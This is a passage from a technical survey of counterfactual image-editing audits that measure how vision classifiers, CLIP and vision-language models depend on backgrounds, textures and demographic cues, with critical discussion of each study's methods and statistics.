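A random background may suit the object quite well or not at all. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, put backgrounds in order. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights $u_i$ for each category $i$, and similar categories tend to have similar lists. The distance between two categories is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_j\|}$$

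Bersch and colleagues put this distance on a common scale for ten classifiers and averaged the results. They labeled each background with the category of the object they had removed from it, so a farmyard that had contained a hen counts as a "hen" background. They then pasted objects from 918 ImageNet categories onto 260 backgrounds and tested 35 networks on the resulting 953,862 pictures.

All 35 networks became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the nearest 25 categories and the farthest 25, with an average drop of 14.5. The newest networks in the test date from 2023, and some are much larger than those Xiao and colleagues used, so larger size and newer designs had not removed the dependence by then. CLIP showed the same decline.

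The researchers checked whether the pasting could explain the decline. Size, position and the other properties they measured hardly varied with distance. Adjusting for these properties and for differences in difficulty among backgrounds and cut-out objects reduced the average decline to 9.9 points. Adjusting for visible edges around the object changed almost nothing.

The average combines very different results for different backgrounds. On 76 of the 260 backgrounds, accuracy tended to rise with distance. These were more often places such as rooms and streets, while the backgrounds with the steepest declines were mostly natural scenes. Bersch and colleagues suggest that people put all sorts of things in a room, whereas a coral reef creates stronger expectations about what will be there, but they didn't test this.

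The result also depends on the distance measure. With distances from WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of word meanings, accuracy fell and then rose. With distances based on the visual similarity of example photographs, it ended about 2 points higher than it began. "Farther" in the main result therefore means farther apart in the way classifiers separate categories, which may not match how a person would judge a scene. The 21 networks from families that contributed nothing to the scale still lost 13.3 points on average, so the decline doesn't come from testing classifiers on a scale built from their own weights.

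Backgrounds also carry information by themselves. With the object removed, six representative networks still named its category 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The networks' accuracy was 12 to 16 points lower for objects on plain black, white or noisy backgrounds than for the original photographs.

Bersch and colleagues examined how the background leads to errors in one vision transformer, which divides a picture into 196 patches and combines what it computes for them into a single summary that determines the label. In some errors, many patches indicated the correct object but the summary did not. The correct category was then almost always among the network's five best guesses. A rule that sometimes swapped the top two guesses, based partly on where in the picture the supporting patches lay, corrected 4,277 of these errors and spoiled 456 correct answers. Overall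 accuracy rose by 5.7 points, but the researchers tuned the rule on the same pictures, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones. Most of the extra errors at large distances were of another kind, in which few patches indicated the correct object.

### Clutter, size, position and direction

A background can also cause errors by being busy, whatever objects usually appear in front of it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-E*, started from 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals and edited each in 11 ways with a diffusion model. To make a background busier, they steered the model towards pictures with more fine detail, measured by adding up the strengths of all the spatial frequencies in the picture:

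$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum \bigl|\mathcal{A}(\mathcal{F}(x))\bigr|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ breaks picture $x$ into waves of different frequencies and $\mathcal{A}$ gives the strength of each. At every denoising step, they put the original animal back inside its outline, with noise added to match that step. This let the model fit the surroundings to the animal, which plain pasting can't do. To change an animal's size, position or direction, they removed it, filled the hole, and blended in a resized, shifted or rotated copy. The smallest copies covered 5% of the picture. On a standard measure of distance from real photographs, where lower is better, the blended pictures scored 32.59 and the pasted ones 50.64.

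Busy backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 9.23 points. The drop may not show reliance on a spurious feature, because clutter can make an animal harder for anyone to see. Li and colleagues chose clutter for that reason, so a comparison with people would help interpret the result. One of their three background settings replaces clutter with adversarial guidance, which makes it closer to an attack than an audit.

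Some networks that resist noise or other distortions did worse on ImageNet-E than ordinary networks. Xiao and colleagues had also found that training a network to withstand small pixel changes did not shrink its background gap. A high score for robustness to noise therefore does not reliably predict how a model will respond to attribute edits.

### Texture and colour

Swapping the background doesn't change an object's texture, so auditors need another edit to test it. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make *cue-conflict images* such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while a ResNet-50 chose the texture about 78% of the time.

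This test has a weakness as an audit, because the correct label for a cat with elephant skin is "cat" only if one has already decided that shape defines the category. The percentages also leave out every answer that matched neither cue, so a network that recognised few of the pictures could still get a high score for shape. But the finding led researchers to train on pictures with randomly replaced textures, which raised the share of shape choices from 22% to 81%. Larger networks have also relied more on shape. In 2023, Google's ViT-22B, with 22 billion weights, chose the shape 87% of the time, though people still did so more often.

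There is less evidence on the colour of everyday objects. In LANCE's results, editing adjectives, which include colour words, changed confidence less than changing the background did. Microscope images of tissue provide a stronger case. Slides from one hospital look pinker and those from another more purple. Delzer and Bender selected 1,000 images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. A ResNet-18 was right on 99% of the validation images, which had the same imbalance. On test images with equal numbers from each combination of hospital and diagnosis, it was right on 55.3% overall and only 9.2% for the worst combination. These images were not edited, and the hospitals' slides may differ in more than colour, so showing that the network relied on colour would require an edit that changed only the colour.

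### Several shortcuts at once

Reducing a classifier's reliance on one feature can make it rely more on another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) tested this with images of cars that usually appeared in front of a matching background and next to a matching object. Training methods that reduced reliance on the background tended to increase reliance on the object, and vice versa. A team that edited only backgrounds would have missed the increased reliance on the object and counted the method as a success. The study also found that ImageNet classifiers, including large ones, associated a translucent watermark with the category "carton".

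Part of the difficulty is that few training pictures break more than one correlation. If 2% of pictures break each of two independent shortcuts, only 0.04% break both, which is fewer than one picture in a training set of 800. Methods that give more weight to rare groups therefore have almost no such pictures to use.

Networks can also learn shortcuts that nobody planted. Delzer and Bender used a tool that groups pictures by which parts most influenced the network, hoping to separate tissue images by hospital. In one test, the tool instead separated them by whether a black bar covered part of the image, which was true of only a few images, all of healthy tissue. With celebrity portraits, it often grouped the pictures by background colour instead of gender. Small training sets make such accidental correlations more likely, and a repair aimed at the known shortcut can leave them in place.

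### Repair as a test of the diagnosis

If a classifier makes mistakes because it relies on a feature, training it on pictures in which that feature no longer predicts the label should correct many of those mistakes. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy on random backgrounds was 17.3 points higher than that of a network trained on the originals, and it varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that kept the object. The gap in accuracy between same-category and random backgrounds nearly disappeared. The training could also have taught the network to ignore rough edges, but that wouldn't explain the smaller gap. The network was less accurate on the original photographs than the one trained on them.

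Bender and colleagues repaired classifiers without deciding in advance which feature to change. Their method, *counterfactual knowledge distillation*, has four steps:

1. Edit each training picture until the classifier changes its answer.
2. Ask a teacher, who can be a person or another network, whether the correct label has changed as well.
3. If it hasn't, add the edited picture to the training set with its old label.
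4. Retrain the classifier on the larger set.

When an edit makes a blond woman look like a blond man, the blond-hair classifier that relied on apparent gender changes its answer to "not blond". The teacher labels the hair as still blond, and the edited image is added to the training set as an example of a blond man, a group that was nearly missing from it.

In the comparison by Delzer and Bender, the quickest and simplest alternative was *deep feature reweighting*, which retrains only the last layer on equal numbers of pictures from every group. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut, in percent:

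| Label and shortcut | Before repair | Last layer only | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background brightness | 51.1 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Smile, watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair, gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| Cancer, hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| Cancer, hospital (weaker correlation) | 75.4 | 81.8 | 75.4 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle, its size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

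Generated counterexamples helped most where the correlation was strong and planted. With the weaker hospital correlation, average accuracy didn't change, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Only the follicle pictures had a correlation that the researchers neither planted nor strengthened, and there the less demanding method did about as well. That test set has only about 150 pictures, too few for a difference of 1.2 points to be meaningful.

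Two checks by Bender and colleagues support the diagnosis. When they replaced the teacher with one that answered at random, the classifier fell to chance level, so the gains didn't come just from having more pictures. They also compared the edits needed to change a classifier's answer before and after the repair. The edits changed the watermark, the make-up or the size of the follicle before the repair, and the smile, the hair colour or the cells that define the follicle's stage afterwards.

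Better accuracy alone is weaker evidence that a classifier relied on the suspected feature, because the repair may have fixed a different problem. The method also improved classifiers trained on data without the planted correlation, and Bender and colleagues infer that it must have corrected other, unknown shortcuts.

The teacher in most of these experiments was a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, which practitioners may not have. The competing methods also had help, in the form of perfect group labels.

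The 2026 study doesn't independently confirm the 2025 one, because their results for generated counterexamples are identical to the first decimal place on all five datasets they share. The later study does add practical warnings. Its validation sets contained only two pictures from each rare group, so a single picture could move the average over four groups by 12.5 points. With so few pictures, a team can easily choose the wrong version of a repaired model.

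### Do different kinds of edit agree?

Pasting an object onto a background the auditor chooses keeps the object's pixels almost unchanged, but the shadows and lighting don't match. Generated edits blend better, but the generator also determines many details the auditor didn't specify. Rendering both object and scene with computer graphics gives the auditor the exact pose, lighting and material in each picture, but the rendered objects may look unlike the classifier's training images even before any edit. Pasting needs a control that uses a background from the same category, generated edits need a reconstruction of the original image, and rendering needs an unaltered rendering.

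Networks that are more accurate on ordinary photographs also tend to be more accurate on changed backgrounds, both in Xiao's pasted pictures and in the ones that Vendrow and colleagues generated from scratch. This is little evidence of how much they rely on backgrounds, because a better network can score higher on both and still lose just as much accuracy when the background changes. Xiao's five ImageNet networks, listed from least to most accurate, had gaps of 13.6, 11.9, 6.0, 8.7 and 7.8 points, so the most accurate one was not the least dependent on backgrounds. Bersch and colleagues found that the size of each network's decline hardly depended on which of two scales they used (a correlation of 0.97), but both scales used the same pasted pictures. Testing whether pasted, generated and rendered edits rank models by reliance in the same order would require running the same networks on the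 same objects with all three.

Tests on real photographs support some of these findings better than others. Researchers tested the classifiers of blond hair, cancer and follicles on real pictures both before and after repairing them. Before repair, one of the blond-hair classifiers was right on only 38.2% of the group of unedited portraits where it did worst. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the correlation in its training data, so the figure doesn't describe classifiers trained on ordinary collections.

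Estimates of how much backgrounds affect ImageNet classifiers come from edited images. Unedited photographs sorted by background also suggest an effect, but they differ in other ways too. ObjectNet is a collection of household objects that people photographed at home from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. Li and colleagues point out that its pictures also differ from ImageNet's in so many ways that a drop in accuracy can't be traced to any one attribute. The preference for texture is even harder to check with unedited photographs, because no real cat has an elephant's skin.

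## Demographic edits shown to vision-language models

An auditor can count a classifier's mistakes, such as labeling a jay "sea lion", but vision-language models that answer in words often face questions with no correct answer, such as how much the person in a photograph earns. If an edit has replaced the person's face, there is no real salary to look up. The auditor can only compare the answers for the two faces and ask whether the face should have made a difference. In hiring and housing it usually shouldn't, because many countries prohibit discrimination there. Most of these audits therefore use the fairness criterion, and they would count a gap between the salaries estimated for men and women as a fault even if it matched the gap in average earnings.

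### Turning answers into numbers

Auditors ask for four main kinds of answer: a choice between two pictures, a choice from a list, a number, or free text. For choices between pictures, they report a *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which the model picks a given group. For numbers, they measure each answer against the average for its own set of matched pictures. If $X_{s,c}$ is the salary that a model suggests for version $c$ of picture set $s$, and $\bar X_s$ is the average over all versions in that set, the effect of version $c$ is

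$$\bar D_c = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\bigl(X_{s,c}-\bar X_s\bigr)$$

Suppose a model offers a young woman $150,000 when she stands in front of a church and $140,000 in front of a mosque, and offers an older man $180,000 and $170,000. For both people, the offers deviate from that person's average by +$5,000 for the church and −$5,000 for the mosque. These deviations don't capture the $30,000 difference between the two people, which may also be a bias.

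Free text is harder to compare. Auditors count how often certain words appear, or have software score each answer for toxicity.

### Generated people

Several early test sets used pictures made entirely by an image generator. SocialCounterfactuals (Phillip Howard and colleagues, 2024) combines social attributes, so an auditor can compare Black women with white men as well as women with men. PAIRS (Kathleen Fraser and Svetlana Kiritchenko, 2024) contains parallel pictures that differ in the race and gender of the person. The researchers ask models questions such as "Is this person a CEO or a secretary?" They also ask for a story to go with each picture and compare the vocabulary of the stories between groups. GenderBias-VL (2025) uses matched pictures to test how much apparent gender influences a model's answers about occupations.

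Howard, Fraser and others later used sets of generated images to test models at scale. According to the summary of that work in *Cultural Counterfactuals*, the models usually wrote nothing toxic, but in the rare worst cases the toxicity differed considerably between social groups.

Researchers still use these sets to measure improvements. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*, shift a model's internal representation of an image towards other social groups and combine the resulting predictions. How much this reduced bias depended on the measure. Gender bias on GenderBias-VL fell by an average of 61%, while in written descriptions of people at work, the difference in stereotypical words fell by 38% and the difference in sentiment by 66%.

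Sets of generated images can make a model look fairer than it is. For example, CLIP recognised gender almost perfectly in SocialCounterfactuals. The obvious remedy is to start from a real photograph and change only the face.

### Ten versions of each photograph

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image to edit 48 photographs, eight each of CEOs, doctors, lawyers, teachers, nurses and cooks. The model produced ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of two genders and five races (white, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern). They instructed it to keep the clothes, pose, expression, apparent age, lighting and background. The resulting 480 pictures form a dataset called FOCUS.

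To check the edits, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the race and gender in a subset of the pictures, and both matched the intended labels in 97.9% of them. This shows that another model can recognize the intended race and gender, but it doesn't rule out other changes to the pictures. The instructions let the hairstyle change where the new face required it. The expression also differed from the usual one for that photograph in 12.1% of the pictures, though leaving those out hardly changed which groups the models found safest to approach.

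REFLECT, the test built on these pictures, has three tasks. In the first, a model gets two versions of one photograph and chooses between them. In the second, it gets one picture and picks a salary bracket or a level of education. In the third, it gets a job title, a short biography and the portrait, and recommends a salary. Chen and colleagues ran the tasks on models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-VL-Plus, Llama 3.2 90B and DeepSeek-VL2.

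### Choosing between two faces

Ten versions of a photograph make 45 pairs, so each question covers 2,160 pairs. The questions were which person appears to have the higher income, which appears better educated, and which the model would feel more comfortable approaching for directions. Each pair appeared once in each order and counted only if the model chose the same face both times.

The models tended to choose men on income and women on safety. White men won most of their income comparisons, and Black women lost to almost every other group. On education, GPT-5 and Gemini tended to choose men, while the results for Llama and Qwen were weaker and more mixed.

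The published measure of how lopsided the choices were converts easily into an average win rate for the favoured group in each pairing, in percent:

| Model | Income | Education | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 92 | 68 |
| GPT-5 | 92 | 89 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89 | 68 | 76 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 88 | 75 | 79 |

A model that chose at random would score about 56, because each pairing has at most 48 photographs and one group tends to come out slightly ahead by luck. The income scores were far higher, and the four models agreed closely on which groups looked richer. They agreed less on how the groups ranked for safety and education.

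A win rate measures how consistently a model favors one face over another, not by how much, so a win rate of 93% can come from a small bias. Suppose a model would recommend a salary of $100,200 for one face and $100,000 for the other on every photograph. If it had to choose between them, it would pick the first face every time, and its win rate would be 100%, even though the salaries differ by only 0.2%.

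The prompt also describes an academic study and includes an instruction to approximate how people in society might judge others by appearance, even if those judgments are stereotyped. A model that knew the common stereotypes would score very high on this test even if it never acted on them otherwise. Chen and colleagues tried three descriptions of how the two pictures were related, and at most 2.7% of the income choices changed, but all three versions kept the instruction about society. The forced choices therefore mainly show which stereotypes the models have learned.

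### Salary brackets and salary offers

In the second task, the models estimate "this person's annual salary" from appearance alone, with no reference to society. DeepSeek-VL2 gave nearly everyone the same salary bracket, so its results are of little use for comparing groups. The other four models put men in higher brackets than women on average, with the largest gap in GPT-5, and put people of most other races in lower brackets than white people.

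These gaps depend heavily on which photographs were in the set. When Chen and colleagues resampled the photographs to estimate the uncertainty, the gap between men and women was distinguishable from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the gaps between races in four of eight. In the forced choices, the gap between men and women was distinguishable from zero in 11 of 12 cases, and the gaps between races in 10 of 12. They also report that a second measure, which compares the whole spread of answers, was above zero in all eight cases. But that measure can't be negative, and chance differences between groups push it above zero even for an unbiased model.

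A smaller check with a second editor, OpenAI's GPT-5 image model, gave mixed results. The researchers edited 12 of the photographs with both editors and compared the direction of the gap in each occupation. The two editors agreed completely for some models and questions, but in 5 of the 12 published comparisons they agreed only half the time, the rate expected by chance. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disparities don't come from a single editor. That seems right about whether gaps exist, but not about their direction in a given occupation.

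Editing narrowed the differences. Gemini's salary answers varied less between groups on FOCUS than on VisBias, a collection of unedited photographs, for both genders and all five races. In unedited photographs, people of different groups appear in different clothes and places, and FOCUS removes those differences. Unequal numbers of photographs could account for part of the gap between the two collections.

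In the third task, the model acts as a hiring manager. It reads one of 50 biographies per occupation, with names and other signs of gender removed, and must reply with a single salary. Each biography appears with every portrait for its occupation, for a total of 24,000 cases. Chen and colleagues report results for three models and stress that some gaps were large, especially for CEOs. The results of their significance tests were less striking. Llama's recommendations varied systematically with race in all six occupations. Gemini's did so for cooks, nurses and teachers, but with no consistent direction across occupations. For GPT-5, only one of 18 tests fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, about what chance alone would produce. A few extreme salaries can create a large average gap without any systematic effect, and extreme salaries are most likely for CEOs.

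### A new face on the old body

A face edit leaves the shoulders, hands and clothes as they were. If the original photograph shows a man in a suit and tie, the female versions have a woman's face above a man's body and tie. A model might react to this mismatch rather than to the change in gender.

To test whether a mismatch between the new face and the original body causes the gaps, Chen and colleagues compared the half of the pictures where the new face had the same gender as the person originally photographed with the half where it didn't. The salary gap between men and women, as a fraction of women's average, was 0.112 when the genders matched and 0.148 when they didn't. For education, the figures were 0.091 and 0.121. They infer that the mismatch isn't the main cause, because a gap remains when face and body match.

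That inference is flawed because a photograph originally shows either a man or a woman, so in the first half the male and female faces never come from the same photograph. Comparing them, like comparing sorted photographs, includes the differences in clothes and settings that the edits were supposed to remove. Suppose the face alone adds 0.130 for men, and the original photographs of men suggest slightly lower salaries than those of women, by 0.018. The gap would then be 0.130 − 0.018 = 0.112 where face and body agree and 0.130 + 0.018 = 0.148 where they don't. This reproduces both results without assuming any reaction to mismatched bodies.

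A cleaner test would compare versions whose bodies suggest neither gender, such as head-and-shoulders crops of people in similar clothes. When the researchers cropped the pictures in another check, the differences between races kept their direction but changed in size, so something outside the face seems to influence the answers.

Editing the whole body would avoid the clash, but it would also change build and dress, so the auditor would again have to choose which cues stand for gender.

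### The same person in a different place

*Cultural Counterfactuals* reverses the design by keeping the person and changing the surroundings. It tests for bias about religion, nationality and wealth, which a face rarely reveals. The researchers generated pictures of people of various races and ages, and the editor FLUX.1 Kontext placed each person in real photographs of places. One group of photographs covers six kinds of religious building, another eight countries, and a third homes and streets at three levels of income. The researchers used real places because generated mosques in early trials had Christian crosses on them. The dataset contains 59,827 pictures in 10,331 sets.

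The editor sometimes left out the person or hid the details that identified the setting. CLIP and another vision-language model screened out these failures, and the editor redid the rejected images. Three of the researchers reviewed 300 of the final images and couldn't recognise the intended setting in 14%, mostly because the original photograph was ambiguous.

The researchers tested eight openly available models. In one question, they told the model that it had just hired the person for a tech job in San Francisco and asked what salary it would pay. The table shows, in thousands of dollars, how much the salary for each country differed from the average for the same person. The last column gives the average for the five models that could usually recognise the country.

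| Country in the background | Qwen2.5-VL | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | +5.3 | +1.7 |
| China | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| United States | +1.6 | +1.4 |
| France | +3.9 | +1.1 |
| South Africa | −1.1 | −0.6 |
| Morocco | −2.3 | −0.8 |
| India | −2.8 | −1.2 |
| Brazil | −5.1 | −3.1 |

The split between richer and poorer countries appears only after excluding the three models that were bad at recognising countries. One of those models offered less rather than more to people shown in the United States. Excluding them is reasonable, since a model can hardly be biased about a country it doesn't recognise, but the remaining five models come from only three families, because three of them are different sizes of InternVL3.

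Wealth had a larger effect in some models. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3-8B offered people in high-income settings salaries roughly $11,000 to $19,000 higher than they offered the same people in low-income settings. Salary differences by religion followed no consistent pattern across models.

The same models tended to suggest a higher rent for a room in Seattle when the person stood in a wealthy setting. A landlord prejudiced against the poor would probably charge them more, so these answers don't fit a simple account of discrimination. The models may associate a shabby street with small sums of money in general. Howard, Su and Fraser, who made the set, count any systematic effect of the scene as bias, whether or not the model treats the person as belonging there.

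To check that blending errors didn't cause the differences, they generated 180 sets of each kind again with two new random seeds. Qwen's gap between the four richer and four poorer countries was $5,593 with the original pictures and $5,632 and $5,426 with the new ones. Molmo-7B's results were less consistent. Its salary gap between rich and poor settings could have been zero with the original pictures but was clearly above zero with the new ones, somewhere between $5,400 and $16,200, so a single set of pictures would not have been enough to judge that model.

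Free-text answers vary between runs, so measuring the effect of an edit requires a baseline from repeated runs on the same picture. When asked for five keywords about a person, Gemma 3 gave almost entirely different ones after the setting in the picture changed. But its keywords overlapped by only 1% between repeated runs, so the difference can't be attributed to the setting. Qwen2.5-VL's keywords overlapped by 80% between repeated runs and by only about 20% between settings, so the setting did change its descriptions.

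The most disturbing answers were rare. One prompt asked models to complete the sentence "This person was arrested yesterday on charges of". Molmo sometimes answered that a person in front of a mosque was a potential terrorist. Across four models, answers about weapons of mass destruction made up 0.19% of completions in religious settings. Of Molmo's answers about such weapons, 34% came from the mosque pictures, about twice the mosque's share of the set.

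### When the model won't answer

Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of their forced choices. In 87% of the discarded cases the model had refused to answer, and in the rest its choice had changed with the order of the pictures. The discarded share was 9% for education, 13% for income and 35% for safety. If a group wins 70% of the answered comparisons and the model leaves 35% unanswered, the group's win rate over all comparisons could be anywhere from 46% to 81%, a range that includes the 50% that would indicate no preference.

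Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, drew 300 prompts from each of four earlier tests and counted refusals by hand. On PAIRS, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% of prompts, GPT-5 refused 52%, and the open model Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused 35%. On VLA-gender, another of the tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 each refused at least 97%.

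An answer of "unsure" is counted as a refusal because it can't be compared between groups. It is also the best answer when a model is asked whether a stranger is a CEO or a secretary. If a product only receives such questions, a model that always declines them has removed the bias. But the association between men and executives may still influence the model's answers to questions it does not decline.

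Refusal rates can also be unequal. InternVL3-8B refused to invent a criminal charge for 93% of people in high-income settings and 79% in low-income settings. It therefore invented charges three times as often for people in low-income settings (21% against 7%), despite its high overall refusal rate.

Auditors usually score refusals as harmless answers or drop them, and neither method works well. The first makes a model that rarely answers look fair, and the second may leave almost no data. For one question about bad influences on society, InternVL3-8B's measured difference in toxicity between income levels rose from 0.03 to 0.16 when the researchers dropped the refusals, but only 0.2% of the sets remained, about five.

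Hirota and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for something unrelated to the photo. They attach a portrait with the note "I've attached my photo" and ask the model for a short story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a technical term, or the answer to an exam question. None of the models refused. The researchers then compare the responses across the genders and races shown in the portraits. GPT-4o wrote about mechanics more often for men and about nurses more often for women.

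They conclude that all 20 models they tested are biased, scoring each from 0 to 100. On stories, GPT-5 scored 14.5 for gender, and the open models scored between 21 and 48. But an unbiased model wouldn't score 0 under the published formula, which averages over every job, personality trait and so on that appears in the stories. A job that appears in only one story is linked to only one gender, so it scores 100. With many rare jobs, the average is well above zero even if the model ignores the photograph. Comparing two random halves of the stories written for women would show how much of each score is noise. The large differences between models, and the stereotyped pattern of mechanics and nurses, suggest that noise doesn't fully explain the scores.

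These portraits are also unedited photographs of different people. Hirota and colleagues balanced the groups by the other recorded attributes and used closely cropped faces, but smiles, lighting and make-up can still differ. Attaching the ten versions of a FOCUS photograph instead would give a matched design with questions that models answer.

### Findings that survive a change of question

The two tasks conflict most clearly on education. In the forced choices, GPT-5 tended to pick men as the better educated. When it saw the same faces one at a time and chose from four levels of education, it rated women higher. Only the forced-choice task included the instruction about society's stereotypes, so either the format or the instruction could have reversed the result.

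Even an added sentence that has nothing to do with stereotypes can change the size of an effect. Cultural Counterfactuals compared an instruction not to stereotype with a neutral one of similar length that told the model to inspect the picture carefully. The neutral instruction cut Molmo's salary differences between rich and poor settings by 37% and raised Qwen's by 39%. The instruction not to stereotype raised Qwen's by 33%, and its effect on Molmo was too small to distinguish from chance.

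The best-supported finding is that the models associate men and white people with money. The association appears in the forced choices, and the salary brackets of all four models that gave usable answers point the same way, but with much more uncertainty. In both tasks, the models had only the picture to go by. When they also had a job title and a biography, the association largely disappeared in GPT-5 and had no consistent direction in Gemini, while Llama's offers still varied with race. The models may give the biography more weight than the portrait.

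The finding that women seem safer to approach comes from a single format. Any claim about which race seems safest also comes from a single format, and the models disagreed on the answer. Wealthy surroundings still affected salary estimates from two models when the pictures were regenerated, and the effect extended to rent estimates, but the researchers asked for each estimate as a single number.

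Across their 20 models, Hirota and colleagues found almost no relation between a model's bias on one task and its bias on another, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.21. Noise in the scores may partly explain the weak correlations. But someone choosing a model to screen job applications can't rely on its bias scores from story or forced-choice tasks, and would have to test it on real applications with edited portraits attached, using the screening system's prompt.

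## Context and expectation in CLIP and vision-language models

An auditor can't check a salary that a model guessed from a portrait, but anyone can count the legs on a chicken. Questions with a checkable answer expose two failures in models that handle images and text. A model can lean on *context*, so that the background or a companion object decides the answer. It can also lean on *expectation*, so that it reports what such things usually look like instead of what the picture shows. The two failures need opposite edits:

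| | Context | Expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Example of an edit | Move a crow from a field to a lake | Give a chicken a third leg |
| Correct answer | Stays the same | Changes |
| The model fails if its answer | Changes | Stays the same |

Giving the chicken a third leg changes the correct answer, unlike an attribute edit, so a high flip rate is a good sign here.

### How an edit changes CLIP's scores

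Since CLIP gives scores instead of written answers, an auditor compares the scores before and after an edit. In *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025) split the score of a picture $x$ with a text $t$ into parts:

$$s(x,t) = \underbrace{e_{\text{obj}}\cdot t}_{\text{object}} + \underbrace{e_{\text{bg}}\cdot t}_{\text{background}} + \underbrace{r\cdot t}_{\text{combination}} + \text{remainder}$$

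$t$ also stands for the list of numbers that CLIP computes from the text. The lists $e_{\text{obj}}$ and $e_{\text{bg}}$ are what the object and the background each contribute to the picture's code, and $r$ is what they add by appearing together. The background's contribution isn't zero even when the object is missing, so CLIP gives an empty scene a score for animals that usually live there.

Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring the last two parts, that CLIP has to choose between "crow" and "heron" for a picture of a crow:

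| | "crow" | "heron" |
|---|---|---|
| The bird | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A lake | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| *Crow on a lake* | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| A field | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| *Crow in a field* | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Moving the crow from the lake to the field raises the score for "crow" by only 0.03, but it also lowers the score for "heron" by 0.06. The lead of "crow" over "heron" therefore goes from −0.02 to 0.07, and the label flips. An auditor who recorded only the score for "crow" would see a third of the change in the lead and miss why the label flipped.

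Peng and colleagues trace the background part to CLIP's training, which raises the score of each picture with its own caption and lowers its score with other pictures' captions. If most photographs of albatrosses show the sea, the sea helps to pick out the right caption, and training strengthens the link. They measure the strength of such a pairing by how much more often an object $o$ and a background $b$ occur together than chance would produce:

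$$\text{PMI}(o,b) = \log\frac{p(o,b)}{p(o)\,p(b)}$$

Their remedy subtracts the background part before CLIP chooses a label but keeps the part for the combination of object and background, since a familiar setting can be real evidence for a label. They report higher accuracy on average and on the groups where CLIP does worst.

### How much of CLIP's error comes from the background?

Agarwal and colleagues, whose edited backgrounds cost one CLIP model nearly 24 points, also measured which regions of a picture CLIP uses. CLIP cuts a picture into small squares, and the researchers group squares with similar codes, so that all the water, for example, tends to fall into one group. For each group $k$, they stop the network from drawing on those squares and recompute the score $s_k$. The group's importance is its share of the total fall in the score:

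$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

The method changes the network's calculation and leaves the pixels alone, so it can't introduce artefacts from an image generator. The researchers count a mistake as background-driven if the important regions lie mainly on the background.

By this measure, the background caused 9.1% of the model's mistakes on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 15.6% on the edited ones. The model mislabelled about 48% of the edited pictures, so it mislabelled 7 or 8% of them because of the background. It mislabelled about 24% of the originals, which gives about 2% if the ImageNet share holds for these categories. The background therefore accounts for roughly 5 of the 24 percentage points of accuracy lost. The true effect is probably between 5 and 24 points, because the method can miss some of the background's influence and the editor can change the object too.

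Across 18 versions of CLIP and its close relatives, accuracy on the edited backgrounds ranged from 48% to 65%, and the background accounted for 14% to 36% of the mistakes. Larger networks were more accurate but not clearly less dependent on the background. Among three trained on the same web collection, the background's share of the mistakes was 16.9%, 16.4% and 17.8% from smallest to largest. Shrinking the object hurt accuracy most, lowering it to between 22% and 39%, and raised the background's share of the mistakes in every version, to as much as 51%. The figures give mixed support to Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that carefully selected training data reduces the dependence. The background's share was 15.7% for a large network trained on a selected collection, against 16.9% for its counterpart trained on less filtered data, but 23.6% for a small network trained on a selected collection,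 against 14.0% for OpenAI's original of similar design.

CounterAnimal, the collection of natural photographs described earlier, involves no editing, but its results depend partly on how the photographs were selected. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it covers 45 kinds of animal and divides the photographs into easy and hard groups by CLIP's own accuracy. This sorting produces some of the 14.5-point gap between the groups, because the hard group is the one on which CLIP did badly. A model not used in the sorting would tend to show a smaller gap even if it relied on backgrounds just as much. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that particular natural scenes are associated with CLIP's mistakes, but weak evidence of how much the scenes contribute to those mistakes or which model relies least on the scenes.

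### SpuriVerse

Backgrounds are easy to suspect. To find dependences that nobody had listed, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started from a model's mistakes. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures from four public tests, and it got 11,225 wrong. They then filtered the mistakes:

1. GPT-4o proposed spurious features that might explain each mistake, which left 1,717 candidates.
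2. People reviewed these and accepted 194.
3. For each one, a language model wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the suspected feature and one without. For example, the weather is sunny in both, but in one a person holds an umbrella.
4. Stable Diffusion generated ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
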